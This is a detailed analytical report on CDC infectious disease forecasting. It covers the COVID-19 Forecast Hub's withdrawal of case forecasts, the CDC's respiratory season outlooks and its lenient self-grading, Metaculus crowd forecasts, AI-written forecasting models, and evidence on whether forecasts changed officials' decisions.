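The hub acted before the CDC did. On 6 September 2021 it cut its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, and on 27 September to one. It also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days, but kept forecasts of deaths at four weeks.

The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In a notice that its parent department, HHS, republished as *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), the CDC cited "low reliability" and explained that too many outcomes had fallen outside the intervals. It said it would keep collecting and analysing the forecasts but would not summarise them "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". The CDC never resumed publication, and the hub stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023.

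The CDC used the same reasoning to withdraw its national forecasts of total deaths, which were part of its best product. The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible* quotes the agency report that announced the withdrawal in almost identical words.

A public agency had thus stopped publishing a prominent forecast because of its poor scores, and had told the public why. The hub kept producing the longer-range forecasts for research, stored them in a separate file and scored them. Researchers could therefore check whether the forecasts had improved, and the Omicron results suggest that the decision to stop publishing them was right.

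Withdrawing the case forecasts still had a drawback, because the ensemble beat the baseline on average and officials who assumed no change instead would have been slightly worse off. But a hospital that plans for the top of a 95% interval expects cases to exceed that level only about one time in forty, so the interval is falsely reassuring when more than half of outcomes fall outside it. The hub's leaders considered widening the intervals to correct for past errors, but worried that they might then be too vague to help anyone make a decision.

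### Was there a rule?

Reich and colleagues wrote that they "did not use any specific pre-established criteria" when deciding which of the hub's forecasts to suspend. After looking at charts of past performance, they informally judged a forecast fit to publish if its 95% intervals never had coverage below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test. They also looked at relative WIS, because coverage is easy to game.

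The CDC used its own criteria to decide which horizons to show each week, but it changed them over time. In some weeks it might show case forecasts for one week ahead and in others for all four. The January 2022 notice did not define "sustained improvements". The hub's leaders were a little more specific, saying that good performance through both the rise and the fall of another wave would persuade them to restore the longer forecasts.

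A test chosen after the results are known is weaker than one fixed beforehand, because whoever chooses it can set the threshold to fit a decision they already favour. It also comes late. Coverage collapsed in November 2020, ten months before the hub shortened its forecast horizons and 13 months before the CDC stopped posting case forecasts. A rule announced in summer 2020 might have removed the longer forecasts during the first winter.

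There were reasons to wait before withdrawing the forecasts. One bad week can produce misses in dozens of states without showing that the method is faulty, and judging forecasters only on surges would favour anyone who constantly predicts one. The hub's leaders found the evidence convincing because the failures lasted several weeks and recurred in several waves.

The three-week test is also harder on long-range forecasts than on short-range ones. If a surge begins without warning, a team forecasting one week ahead misses the first week and can then adjust. A team forecasting four weeks ahead has already issued its forecasts for the first four weeks of the surge, so one surprise can produce four bad weeks in a row, enough to fail the test. A government office that made monthly forecasts of AI capabilities a year ahead would have issued about twelve before the first one resolved, so any stopping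 rule based on scores would be slow to take effect.

The CDC later used a standing procedure for hospital admission forecasts. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, one version of the ensemble included only the forecast horizons that CDC rules allowed based on recent performance, and the hub updated the selection regularly. With such a procedure, an agency can shorten the forecast horizon when scores fall and lengthen it when they recover, without defending a special decision each time.

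### The hub under the CDC

After the university hub closed in spring 2024, the CDC set up its own. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the new repository to 17 September 2024.

CDC's new *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* requires teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions and, since June 2025, has also let them forecast COVID-19's share of emergency department visits. It does not collect forecasts of cases or deaths. CFA began publishing the emergency department forecasts in February 2026. These visits tend to change one to two weeks before admissions do, so they provide some of the early warning that officials once sought from cases. The hub's deadline and format now match FluSight's.

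Far fewer teams submit forecasts now than during the pandemic. The university hub received 44 models in the last week of 2021, while the CDC had 13 eligible forecasts of hospital admissions and four of emergency visits in mid-October 2026. The agency warns that individual models can outperform the ensemble, especially when the ensemble contains few models. It still warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes.

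Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group, publishes scores for the hub's models as an eight-week moving average, so a decline in performance can show up during the season. Its charts from February 2026 include several of CFA's models alongside the ensemble and the baseline. Delphi leaves CFA's PyRenew models out of one comparison because they cover too few horizons.

### Forecasting models written by AI

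Those charts also include an entry from Google whose models were written by an AI system. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes an earlier version. A large language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure chooses which programs to develop further. The hub suits this method because it provides a clear task, a numerical score and years of data.

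Aygün and colleagues tested their system on the 2024–25 season after it had ended. They reported an average WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that nearly all of this advantage came from a flaw in the test. The hub's teams had worked from the counts available each week, some of which were badly wrong. Google's system worked from the corrected counts. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed:

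| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the count had barely changed, Google's system and the ensemble were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of Google's total advantage. In those nine, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and Google's was 88. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they ignored differences in the data available at the time, but they probably underestimated the effect of those differences. Bracher and Funk still considered it impressive that an automated system had matched the ensemble.

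Google then entered a revised system in the hubs for 2025–26, submitting its forecasts before the outcomes were known. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports on this test. Its co-authors include Nicholas Reich, who helped lead the original hub. Bracher and Funk confirm that Google's entry topped the leader boards for COVID-19, flu and RSV.

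That result shows that AI-written models can beat the CDC's ensembles under the same conditions as everyone else. It is less certain that they will keep doing so, since a different model has led FluSight in each of its last five seasons. The result also does not validate the earlier claim, because Google had substantially changed the system, which now combined several AI-written models instead of selecting one.

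## The respiratory season outlook and its published self-evaluation

The weekly hubs collect thousands of forecasts that can be scored, each covering only the next few weeks. A forecast of AI capabilities would have to cover months or years, rely partly on expert judgement and be based on few past cases. The CDC product closest to that is CFA's respiratory disease season outlook, which the agency has published since 2023. Around the end of each summer, the agency uses it to tell hospitals and health departments what to expect from COVID-19, flu and RSV that winter. After the season, the CDC publishes an evaluation of its own outlook.

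The main forecast is of the combined peak, the highest weekly hospitalisation rate for the three diseases together. The CDC measures this rate with RESP-NET, a surveillance network that covers 8–10% of the US population.

### How the CDC makes the outlook

The CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024) defined three possible results for the combined peak: similar to the previous season's (within 20% either way), at least 20% lower, or at least 20% higher. Nineteen specialists answered a questionnaire that the CDC designed with Metaculus. They then discussed their disagreements at a workshop and could revise their answers. They gave a 54% chance to a similar peak, 28% to a lower one and 18% to a higher one. The CDC's headline forecast was a peak "similar to or lower than last season", which it gave a roughly 80% chance, with low confidence.

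A probability is different from a confidence level. A forecaster can give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads with high confidence, and a team they have never seen a 50% chance of winning with low confidence. Only the probability can be scored. The confidence level is also easily dropped when a forecast is repeated. For example, the American Hospital Association's *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations* (2024) repeated the "nearly 80% chance" without mentioning that confidence was low.

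The CDC's headline forecast for the 2025–2026 season was that the combined peak would "likely" be within 20% of the previous season's, but it gave no numerical probability. *CDC projects hospitalization burden for 2025–2026 respiratory season* (Moura, 2025) reported the agency's confidence as low to moderate. Readers can judge whether the forecast was right, but they can't calculate a Brier score for it without a numerical probability.

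The other inputs are historical data and computer models, and the models use some of the experts' answers. In 2024, for example, each expert gave a 50% interval for how well the flu vaccine would prevent hospitalisation. The CDC took the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits, which gave a range of 33% to 50%, and used 41% in its model. Early estimates for adults from two networks that winter were 41% and 55%. The CDC described both as in line with the experts' range, although 55% is outside it. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so this miss doesn't show that the experts forecast badly, but the CDC graded them loosely by describing it as in line with their range.

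The CDC promised to update the 2024–25 outlook every two months, and did so in October, December and February. According to Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS, 2025), the CDC made the same promise for 2025–26. But the CDC's *Respiratory Disease Season Outlooks*, which lists the whole series, shows only two updates that season, in December and March. An October update would have fallen during the government shutdown.

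The CDC has published nine updates in three seasons, including four to the first outlook, for 2023–24. None changed the main forecast, but they did change the forecasts for individual diseases and the CDC's confidence in them. Slides from December 2025, published by CORI (2026), a centre that works with state and local health departments, show two such changes. CFA removed "or higher" from its forecast that the COVID-19 peak would be "similar or higher", because no new variant had appeared that could evade existing immunity. It also cut its confidence in a moderate flu season to low, because a new branch of the H3N2 strain was spreading. CFA explained both changes, so an official could see what evidence had prompted them.

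### Scenarios that are "not a forecast"

The CDC says the outlook offers possible scenarios and "was not intended as a prediction or a forecast". But its headline, a 54% chance of a similar peak, is a forecast in the ordinary sense. The CDC's description better fits the scenario projections that accompany the headline.

In 2023 the CDC built its scenarios from parts of earlier winters. Scenario A combined a moderate COVID-19 wave with moderate flu, peaking three weeks apart, and produced a combined peak about 20% lower than the previous season's. Scenario B combined the same COVID-19 wave with the severe flu of 2017–18, peaking in the same week, and produced a peak similar to the previous season's. CDC's *Evaluating the 2023-2024 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* reports that the actual peak fell between the two and concludes that the scenarios provided "useful ranges". But the COVID-19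 peak was lower than in either scenario and the RSV peak was higher, so the combined peak fell within the range partly because these errors offset each other.

The CDC's COVID-19 scenarios for the next season depended on when the summer wave peaked. In Scenario A, the wave was still growing in October, and the CDC projected a late-December peak of 7.2 to 9.7 weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people. In Scenario B, the wave peaked before October, and the CDC projected a smaller second wave that would peak in mid-January at 4.2 to 5.8 per 100,000.

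By its October update, the CDC knew that the summer wave had peaked in the week ending 10 August, which pointed to Scenario B under the August wording. The agency instead expected a winter closer to Scenario A, reasoning that a larger or longer summer wave would have left more people immune. The actual peak was 4.2, at the bottom of the range for Scenario B. The CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* says the two scenarios provided "useful bounds" but does not mention that the agency had favoured the wrong one in October. If the agency had committed in August to a rule for choosing between the scenarios, it would have had to follow the rule or explain why it didn't.

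The CDC replaced these scenarios in December 2024, after a variant it had assumed would emerge by November did not appear. It ran 100 simulations with a new variant and 100 without. Without a new variant, it expected either no substantial winter wave or a wave "much smaller" than the summer's. No new variant emerged, and the CDC counted the smaller winter wave as a match. But it had reported peaks of 4.8 in summer and 4.2 in winter from its COVID-19 surveillance network. That fall of about 12% would count as similar under the CDC's own 20% rule.

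In 2025–26 the assumptions behind one of the CDC's COVID-19 scenarios came true, so the outcome could test it. According to RT Magazine, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, the CDC projected a COVID-19 peak of 6.7 to 9.5 if a new immune-evading variant emerged and 3.8 to 5.9 if none did. None took hold, and the peak was 2.0. The comparison is rough because the model used hospitalisations estimated from emergency department visits, and those estimates later diverged from the numbers hospitals reported. But the CDC found that refitting the model to the reported numbers did not change its projections much, and it acknowledged that they had been too high. The projected timing was much more accurate, with a median peak date of 10 January, about a week after the actual peak.

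CFA also writes scenarios for particular outbreaks. The CDC lists assessments that set out three plausible courses for Ebola in Uganda and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo over three months, as well as assessments for Marburg virus in Ethiopia and measles in South Carolina. Such scenarios can help officials prepare for several possibilities, but they can't be scored unless each has a probability.

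### Grading the forecasts for 2025–26

Combined hospitalisations peaked in the week ending 3 January 2026, at 16.6 per 100,000 people. This was 15% below the previous season's peak of 19.5, so the CDC correctly forecast that the peak would be within 20% of the previous season's.

CDC overestimated the COVID-19 peak twice. In its August outlook, it predicted a peak similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2, and in its December update, it predicted a similar peak. The actual peak was 2.0. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* states plainly that the result differed from both predictions. It suggests several possible reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder variants and less testing in hospitals, but does not say which mattered most.

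The CDC was more lenient about RSV. It had forecast a peak within 20% of the previous season's 3.9, and the actual peak was 3.0. In its evaluation, the CDC called this "approximately 20% lower" and consistent with the outlook, but the fall was 23%, outside the forecast range. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values, just under 3.05 and 3.85, would give a fall of nearly 21%.

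The CDC may have kept an earlier verdict after the data changed. The March update of CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) listed a rate of 3.2 for the same peak week, 18% below the previous season's, which would have been a hit. Hospital reports that arrived later lowered the rate to 3.0. A resolution rule that named the data source and the date to read it in advance would have prevented the ambiguity.

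The CDC expected a flu season of moderate severity "based on the peak week of influenza hospitalizations". Its severity system did classify the season as moderate, but that system also takes account of outpatient visits and deaths, according to CDC's *2025-2026 United States Flu Season*. The hospitalisation peak alone makes the forecast look doubtful. It was 13.3, well above the 10.2 that the CDC had used for a severe flu peak in its first outlook, and almost the same as the previous winter's 13.5, reported in CIDRAP's *US data highlight severity of 2024-25 flu season*. The CDC had classified that previous season as high severity.

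The table applies the 20% rule strictly to two seasons of forecasts. Peaks are weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people, and the confidence levels for COVID-19 and flu in 2025–26 are from the December update.

| Season and disease | CDC's forecast | Confidence | Previous peak | Actual peak | Change | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 combined | Similar or lower | Low | 21 | 19.3 | −8% | Yes |
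| 2024–25 COVID-19 | Similar or lower | Moderate | 7.8 | 4.2 | −46% | Yes |
| 2024–25 flu | Similar or lower | Moderate | 8.9 | 13.5 | +52% | No |
| 2024–25 RSV | Similar or lower | Moderate | 4.2 | 3.9 | −7% | Yes |
| 2025–26 combined | Similar | Low to moderate | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% | Yes |
| 2025–26 COVID-19 | Similar | Moderate | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% | No |
| 2025–26 flu | Moderate severity | Low | 13.5 | 13.3 | −1% | Yes, by the CDC's classification |
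| 2025–26 RSV | Similar | Moderate | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% | No |

Five of the eight forecasts were correct, or six by the CDC's count. All three forecasts made with less than moderate confidence were correct, compared with only two of the five made with moderate confidence. Eight forecasts are far too few to show that the confidence levels are misleading, but there is no sign yet that they help readers judge which forecasts will be correct.

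The worst miss was the flu forecast for 2024–25. The experts thought the peak would most likely be similar to the previous season's or lower, but it was the highest weekly rate since 2010–11. The combined forecast was still right, because the COVID-19 peak had nearly halved and came a month before the flu peak. The outlook would have helped a hospital plan its total number of beds that winter, but not decide how much flu medicine to stock.

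The CDC deserves credit for publishing these evaluations, including the misses. Because it publishes the underlying rates, anyone can check its arithmetic on RSV. But the office that made the forecasts decided afterwards which outcomes counted as consistent with them, and its doubtful decisions mostly went in its own favour.

### Is "similar to last season" a forecast worth having?

FluSight's baseline repeats last week's number. The obvious equivalent for a yearly outlook would repeat last year's number. The CDC's main forecast for 2025–26 did this, with a margin of 20% on either side, so it could not beat that baseline.

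Repeating last year's number has worked well so far. The combined peak fell by 8% in 2024–25 and 15% in 2025–26, and the CDC cited the steadiness of recent peaks as evidence for its forecast. A forecast that nothing unusual is likely is of some use to a hospital manager, who might otherwise prepare for a much worse winter. But making one takes little expertise, and a record of successes in ordinary seasons cannot show whether the experts would recognise an unusual season in advance.

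The margin is also wide enough that the combined forecast can count as right even when the forecast for one disease is badly wrong. In 2025–26, any combined peak from 15.6 to 23.4 would have counted as similar. If COVID-19 had peaked at 4.2 in that week, as the CDC expected, instead of 2.0, the total would have been 18.8, which is also within that range.

The flu forecast for 2025–26 did depart from the baseline. The CDC expected a milder season partly because it had never recorded two high-severity seasons in a row since its assessments began in 2003–04. The severity classification matched that expectation, but a forecaster who repeated the previous season's peak would have been almost exactly right about hospitalisations.

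The 2024–25 percentages were more useful than the later wording because they showed which way the experts leaned. The experts thought a large fall was more likely than a large rise, but they gave a large rise an 18% chance, high enough that a cautious hospital might well prepare for it. If experts gave such percentages every year, the CDC could compare them with how often peaks had risen or fallen by 20% in the past. This test would be slow because there is only one combined peak a year, but separate forecasts for each disease, region and age group would speed it up.

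The CDC has made the same main forecast for 2026–27. On 4 December 2026, its *Respiratory Illnesses Data Channel* (2026) stated that the agency still expected a combined peak similar to last season's. If "similar" still means within 20%, the forecast range is 13.3 to 19.9. This season may be a harder test because flu activity rose early. In her newsletter *Outbreak Outlook*, Rivers (2026) estimated in mid-October that emergency department visits for flu were about six weeks ahead of the previous year. A few days later, ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported that the rate was the highest for that point in the season since 2010, though still fairly low. An early season does not necessarily have a higher peak, so neither report shows that the outlook is wrong.

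### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus, which helped the CDC put questions to its experts in 2024, runs its own forecasting project on the same diseases. Anyone can take part, and five of the site's most accurate forecasters are paid to contribute. Unlike the CDC, it gives a median and a 50% interval for each peak, and it publishes monthly updates.

Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025), the update of 24 October, can be compared with the outcomes and with a baseline that repeats the previous season's peak:

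| Peak per 100,000 | Metaculus median (50% interval) | Outcome | Metaculus error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 17.4 (14.7–20.9) | 16.6 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Flu | 9.8 (8.4–11.2) | 13.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| COVID-19 | 4.1 (2.8–5.9) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| RSV | 3.5 (2.9–4.0) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Two of the four outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals, which is the number expected on average. The crowd did much better than the baseline on the combined peak, but its forecast was too low for flu and too high for COVID-19, and these errors partly cancelled out. RSV peaked late, in the week ending 21 February, but the crowd's median forecast was 5 January. The crowd had two months more data than the CDC had in August, so the comparison does not show that its methods are better than those of the CDC's experts.

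The crowd's clearer advantage is that it expressed doubt as probabilities. Both groups became more worried about flu as the new H3N2 branch spread. The CDC kept its forecast of a moderate season and lowered its confidence. Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of a high or very high severity season from 24% in October to 44% in January, then lowered it to 17% by late February, after cases had fallen. An official could see how much the estimated risk had changed, and each number can be scored against the CDC's final classification.

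The crowd's worst forecast was for measles. In October 2025, its median forecast was 721 US cases in 2026, with a 50% interval of 306 to 1,572. The forecasters had noticed that years with many cases were usually followed by years with far fewer, though they also allowed for falling vaccination rates. When Metaculus published *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026) on 27 February, the country already had 1,136 confirmed cases, and the median forecast had risen to more than 5,000.

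Regular updates helped here because anyone following the forecast could see it change while most of the year was still ahead. But the October interval had given officials little warning, and the pattern of quiet years after bad ones was unreliable once the conditions behind it had changed. AI forecasters would face the same danger if they relied on a past trend that was about to change.

Metaculus's presentation of the numbers also caused problems. The October update gives an 8% chance of more than 2,000 cases in one sentence and an 8% chance of more than 5,000 in another, so one of the figures is probably wrong. In February, both the median and the top of the interval were "more than 5,000", apparently because the question's scale ended there. Forecasters could no longer show whether they expected 6,000 cases or 20,000. That month, Metaculus also had to use only the professionals' forecasts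 for the size of the COVID-19 peak because some entries from the public were erroneous.

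## How outbreak forecasts reached officials, and what they changed

The CDC's scores and self-evaluations compare forecasts with outcomes. They don't measure whether officials read a forecast, acted on it, or made better decisions because of it. There is good evidence that outbreak forecasts reach officials and some evidence, mostly from officials and forecasters themselves, that they influence decisions, but very little that the decisions improve as a result.

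### The Omicron warning of December 2021

CFA's first major warning came four months before its official launch. The CDC estimated that the Omicron variant's share of new US infections rose from 0.4% on 4 December 2021 to 2.9% a week later. The share was doubling about every two and a half days. At that pace, Omicron would cause half of new infections before Christmas.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Omicron is spreading rapidly in the U.S* (2021), the CDC described two scenarios to the leaders of four public health organisations on 14 December. One was a huge wave of infections that would peak as soon as January, while Delta and flu were also spreading. The other was a smaller surge in the spring. It was unclear which was more likely. Senior members of the administration also received the scenarios while they were debating new measures against the virus.

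Accounts differ on whose models these were. The newspaper credited the experts recruited that August by the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, who became CFA's first staff. The CDC replied that the meeting had covered results from various modelling groups but no government models. A launch announcement reposted by the American Economic Association may reconcile the two accounts, since it describes CFA as assembling models with academic partners. One such group, the UT COVID-19 Modeling Consortium (2021) at the University of Texas, chose its Omicron assumptions after discussions with the CDC.

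CFA's report came out on 20 December, six days after the briefing, according to Public Health Ontario (2022). Its scenarios varied how well Omicron evaded immunity and how much faster it spread than Delta. By then the CDC considered the faster scenarios a better fit to the data. According to *Daily Covid-19 case numbers with Omicron ‘could exceed previous peaks,’ CDC warns* (Nedelman, 2021), the report concluded that a national surge was likely within weeks, that daily infections could pass all earlier peaks, and that hospitals could face surges even if Omicron was milder, because so many people would fall ill at once.

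The warning was right. At a briefing on 15 December, Walensky put the average at about 117,900 cases a day, less than half the peak of the previous January (White House, 2021). By 6 January, Omicron was driving the largest US wave so far and straining health care around the country (Bouchnita, Fox and colleagues, 2022, *COVID-19 Scenario Projections*). The COVID-19 hub's case forecasts failed badly that month. The scenario modellers probably benefited from using data from Denmark, Norway and Britain, where Omicron was already spreading fast, while recent US case counts mostly reflected Delta.

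The CDC's warning was also easier to get right than the hub's forecasts because it gave no probabilities. A statement that infections "could exceed previous peaks" would not have been wrong if infections had stayed below those peaks.

It is harder to establish what officials did with the warning. CFA's Dylan George claimed in KFF Health News' *CDC Creates A Forecasting Center* that government leaders had several weeks' notice of the surge and that this influenced policy. But on 2 December, before the briefing, President Biden had already announced a winter plan based on vaccination, boosters and testing. On 17 December the White House's COVID-19 coordinator, Jeff Zients, was still relying on vaccines and boosters, and promised not to let Omicron disrupt work and school, according to The Washington Times (2021). The warning may have led officials to speed up measures they had already planned,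 but none of these accounts identifies a decision that officials would have made differently without it.

There was also little time to respond. Lori Tremmel Freeman, who led the national association of county and city health officials (NACCHO), said in *Experts weigh in on CDC's new forecasting center for infectious diseases* (Thompson, 2022) that the CDC's predictions had impressed her, but that her first thought was "We're not ready." Rapid tests and treatments were scarce and vaccination was lagging. She seems to have misremembered some details, since she recalled the CDC predicting in December that Omicron would enter the country in four weeks, when a Houston hospital system had already detected it on 29 November. But the state health officials' association had made the same complaint about testing on the day of the briefing. A country can't make up a shortage of tests with three weeks'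 warning, though a hospital can rearrange its shifts in that time.

Officials also wanted to know how severe Omicron would be. CFA produced the first US estimates showing that it caused milder illness than Delta, working with the health provider Kaiser Permanente and researchers at Berkeley. Walensky presented the estimates to the White House on 11 January, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2022). The Omicron wave was already the country's largest by then.

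### Measles in a Chicago shelter

The best-documented use of CFA's forecasts was in a much smaller outbreak. On 4 March 2024, Chicago's health department learned of a suspected measles case in a migrant shelter housing about 1,900 people. On 8 March it began searching for other cases, and over three days it gave 882 vaccine doses. At the city's request, modellers from CFA and other parts of the CDC simulated the outbreak several times a week as new cases came in.

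*Real-Time Use of a Dynamic Model* (Masters, Holmdahl and colleagues, 2024) gives these forecasts of the final number of cases among residents. The actual number was 52.

| Data up to | Cases so far | Median forecast (50% range) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 7 | 29 (20–39) | 23 too low |
| 18 March | 18 | 38 (31–41) | 14 too low |
| 25 March | 47 | 60 (57–65) | 8 too high |
| 1 April | 51 | 60 (58–63) | 8 too high |
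| 8 April | 52 | 58 (56–60) | 6 too high |

None of the five ranges contained 52, although a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three to contain it. Five forecasts of one outbreak are weak evidence, because a single wrong assumption can make them all wrong. But Masters and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges reflected only chance variation, not uncertainty about the model's assumptions, which would make them too narrow. The model also predicted that the last patient's rash would appear between 16 and 20 April, but it appeared on 4 April.

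The modellers changed the model during the outbreak and recalculated all the published forecasts with the final version, so the table doesn't record what officials saw either. A forecast hub would have kept the original forecasts.

In the model, one infected person in the shelter would infect 25 others if nobody were immune, compared with the usual estimate of 12 to 18. Chicago's health department used this finding, along with cases among residents who had received one dose, to argue for a second round of vaccination. It also recommended that shelter staff and essential visitors show proof of immunity. City leaders, other agencies and health care providers received the forecasts to help them plan.

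Masters and colleagues also estimated how much the city's response had helped. In their simulations, the chance of 100 or more cases was 69% with no response, 1% with the actual response, and 8% with vaccination delayed by a week. These figures support fast vaccination, but they do not measure the value of forecasting. The city had finished its first vaccination drive by 10 March, a day before the first forecast in the table. The forecasts could have improved later decisions on second doses and proof of immunity, but the simulations did not test those decisions.

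### State and hospital planning

States have used forecasts to plan hospital capacity, but fewer details are available. In June 2020, California's health department launched a public tool that collected models, mostly from academic groups. The tool offered forecasts of hospitalisations, intensive care admissions and deaths for the state and its regions and counties, according to *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*. In Utah, researchers used forecasts to advise hospitals on surges of COVID-19 patients and to help health departments plan vaccine distribution. The CDC, which now funds the researchers, gave this account but did not describe what the hospitals did with the advice.

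In spring 2023, the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), with CFA's support, surveyed agencies about their use of forecasts. *Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (Poulin and Taylor, 2024) reported answers from 28 states and territories. Nineteen used forecasts to inform communication and decisions. Twenty-one knew about CFA's materials, and 13 used them. One agency had gone through the COVID-19 models with the chief medical officers of its state's three largest health systems. Another used hospitalisation forecasts to help make sure it had enough beds. ASTHO did not ask whether acting on forecasts made agencies better prepared.

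One agency said CFA's work on mpox, which spread internationally in 2022, had come "too late", and that it had been following British forecasts instead. Another had stopped making its own forecasts because they were often inaccurate and some stakeholders had objected. A third said officials often discussed models internally but seldom cited them in public to justify a decision. If that is common, public records will understate the influence of forecasts.

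An agency that did not use forecasts said it would help to see how predictions compared with what happened later. The CDC publishes these comparisons for flu, but they may not be reaching the people who could use them to decide how much to trust the forecasts.

### How the CDC delivers its forecasts

At its launch, CFA expected to have about 100 staff, a third of them working to explain its results. Rivers cited the National Weather Service as an example. It used to issue bulletins about falling barometric pressure, but after studying how people judged risk, it began to warn them instead that the wind might uproot small trees.

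In 2023 CFA and its partners held more than 25 listening sessions, workshops and other meetings to find out what officials needed in an outbreak. According to the CDC's *2024 Annual Report* on the centre, CFA also showed health departments early versions of its estimates of whether COVID-19 and flu infections were growing in each state, and revised them in response to comments. These were the CDC's first growth estimates for individual states.

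Most decisions about outbreaks are local, so CFA also pays outside groups to work with local officials. In 2023 it set up Insight Net, a network with 13 funded partners, including universities. By August 2026, the CDC's *Insight Net* page listed 180 more partners in 30 states, Puerto Rico and Guam, along with more than $148 million in awards. The network had developed or adapted 155 tools and trained more than 1,000 people. These totals measure output, and health departments may never have used some of the tools.

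One outbreak simulator spread from state to state in 2025, when measles broke out in several parts of the country. A Texas group worked on it with Austin's health department so that schools could see how vaccination would affect an outbreak. Insight Net partners in Utah adapted it to estimate the effect of quarantine, and partners in South Carolina used it to compare responses in schools.

Tools like this have a different purpose from FluSight. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an Insight Net working group, calls models that simulate transmission "notoriously poor at forecasting" but recommends them for comparing possible responses. One agency in the ASTHO survey found comparisons of interventions more practical than predictions of spread. For a disease that has not yet reached a state, the guide suggests a simple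 calculation in which cases double at a fixed rate. For COVID-19 in Michigan, the calculation gives 4,100 reported cases a day six weeks after the first infection, with a 95% range of 1,500 to 15,100. That range is too wide for planning staff numbers, but if even the low end would overwhelm the health department, officials know they need to prepare.

In early October 2026 the CDC launched a website that shows how flu could spread in local communities. The agency says the tool identifies state peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community peaks up to a week and a half earlier (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026). This is plausible because the tool uses estimates of epidemic growth, and infections usually start to fall before hospital admissions do.

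The station's report does not specify which earlier approaches the CDC compared the tool with, which seasons it tested, or how often the tool announced a peak too soon. Premature announcements matter because a tool that took every brief dip as a sign that the peak had passed would also detect the real peak early. A hospital that relied on such a tool might release extra staff just before admissions rose again. The winter of 2026–27 is the tool's first full season in public use.

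### Do forecasts improve decisions?

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of outbreak forecasts by asking people whether they use them. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 US public health practitioners who dealt with flu outbreaks. Twenty-five knew that flu forecasts existed. Seven said that they or their colleagues had looked at forecasts from Columbia University, where the researchers worked, and two had used them in decisions. One of the two had changed how they communicated with the public and had prepared a health care facility. The sample was small. People interested in models were also probably more likely to respond, so use among practitioners in general may have been even lower.

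A 2019 review, *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses*, found "limited evidence" that forecasts led to better decisions in outbreaks. It attributed this to forecasts that were too uncertain for operational use, especially early on, and to weak links between modellers and officials.

The pandemic produced far more forecasts but only slightly better evidence of whether they helped officials. *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) surveyed 112 people who had worked on the US response, and still described existing information about how useful particular projects were as "largely anecdotal". Among people who used data and models, 70% said that working with researchers had improved their understanding of the situation, and more than half said it had directly affected their decisions. These results are encouraging,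 but the participants came from professional mailing lists and were judging their own decisions, in some cases more than three years later. Only a third of the modellers who had worked with officials ever heard whether their work had been useful.

Interviews help explain why some officials ignore forecasts. Crouch, Allen and colleagues interviewed 23 state and local health department staff in Montana, Utah and Washington for *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025). Small counties often had too few cases for a reliable local forecast, while forecasts for larger areas did not reflect local conditions. Departments that could not require masks had no use for scenarios about them. A specialist at one state agency argued that policymakers "shouldn't trust them that much", because COVID-19 forecasts were still not very good. *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making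 in North Carolina* found similarly mixed views in the first year of the pandemic, and identified a lack of local models as one obstacle.

Better scores alone may not persuade these officials. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, an international study based on 143 survey responses and 13 interviews, concluded that forecasts gained credibility through personal trust, institutional relationships and local relevance as well as technical quality. It also found that 72% of respondents in high-income countries valued having uncertainty shown explicitly, compared with 23% in low-income countries. In the United States, CORI was recruiting health department staff in December 2025 for two studies, one on which charts of uncertainty people interpret correctly and the other on which measures of accuracy officials would find most useful.

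None of this research compares decisions made with a forecast to similar decisions made without one. Hospitals could make this comparison at little expense. Each would write down its staffing plan before reading the weekly forecast and again afterwards, then check which plan better suited the number of patients who came. After a few seasons in many hospitals, the CDC would know whether its forecasts had helped, as well as whether they had been accurate.

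### Money, staff and independence

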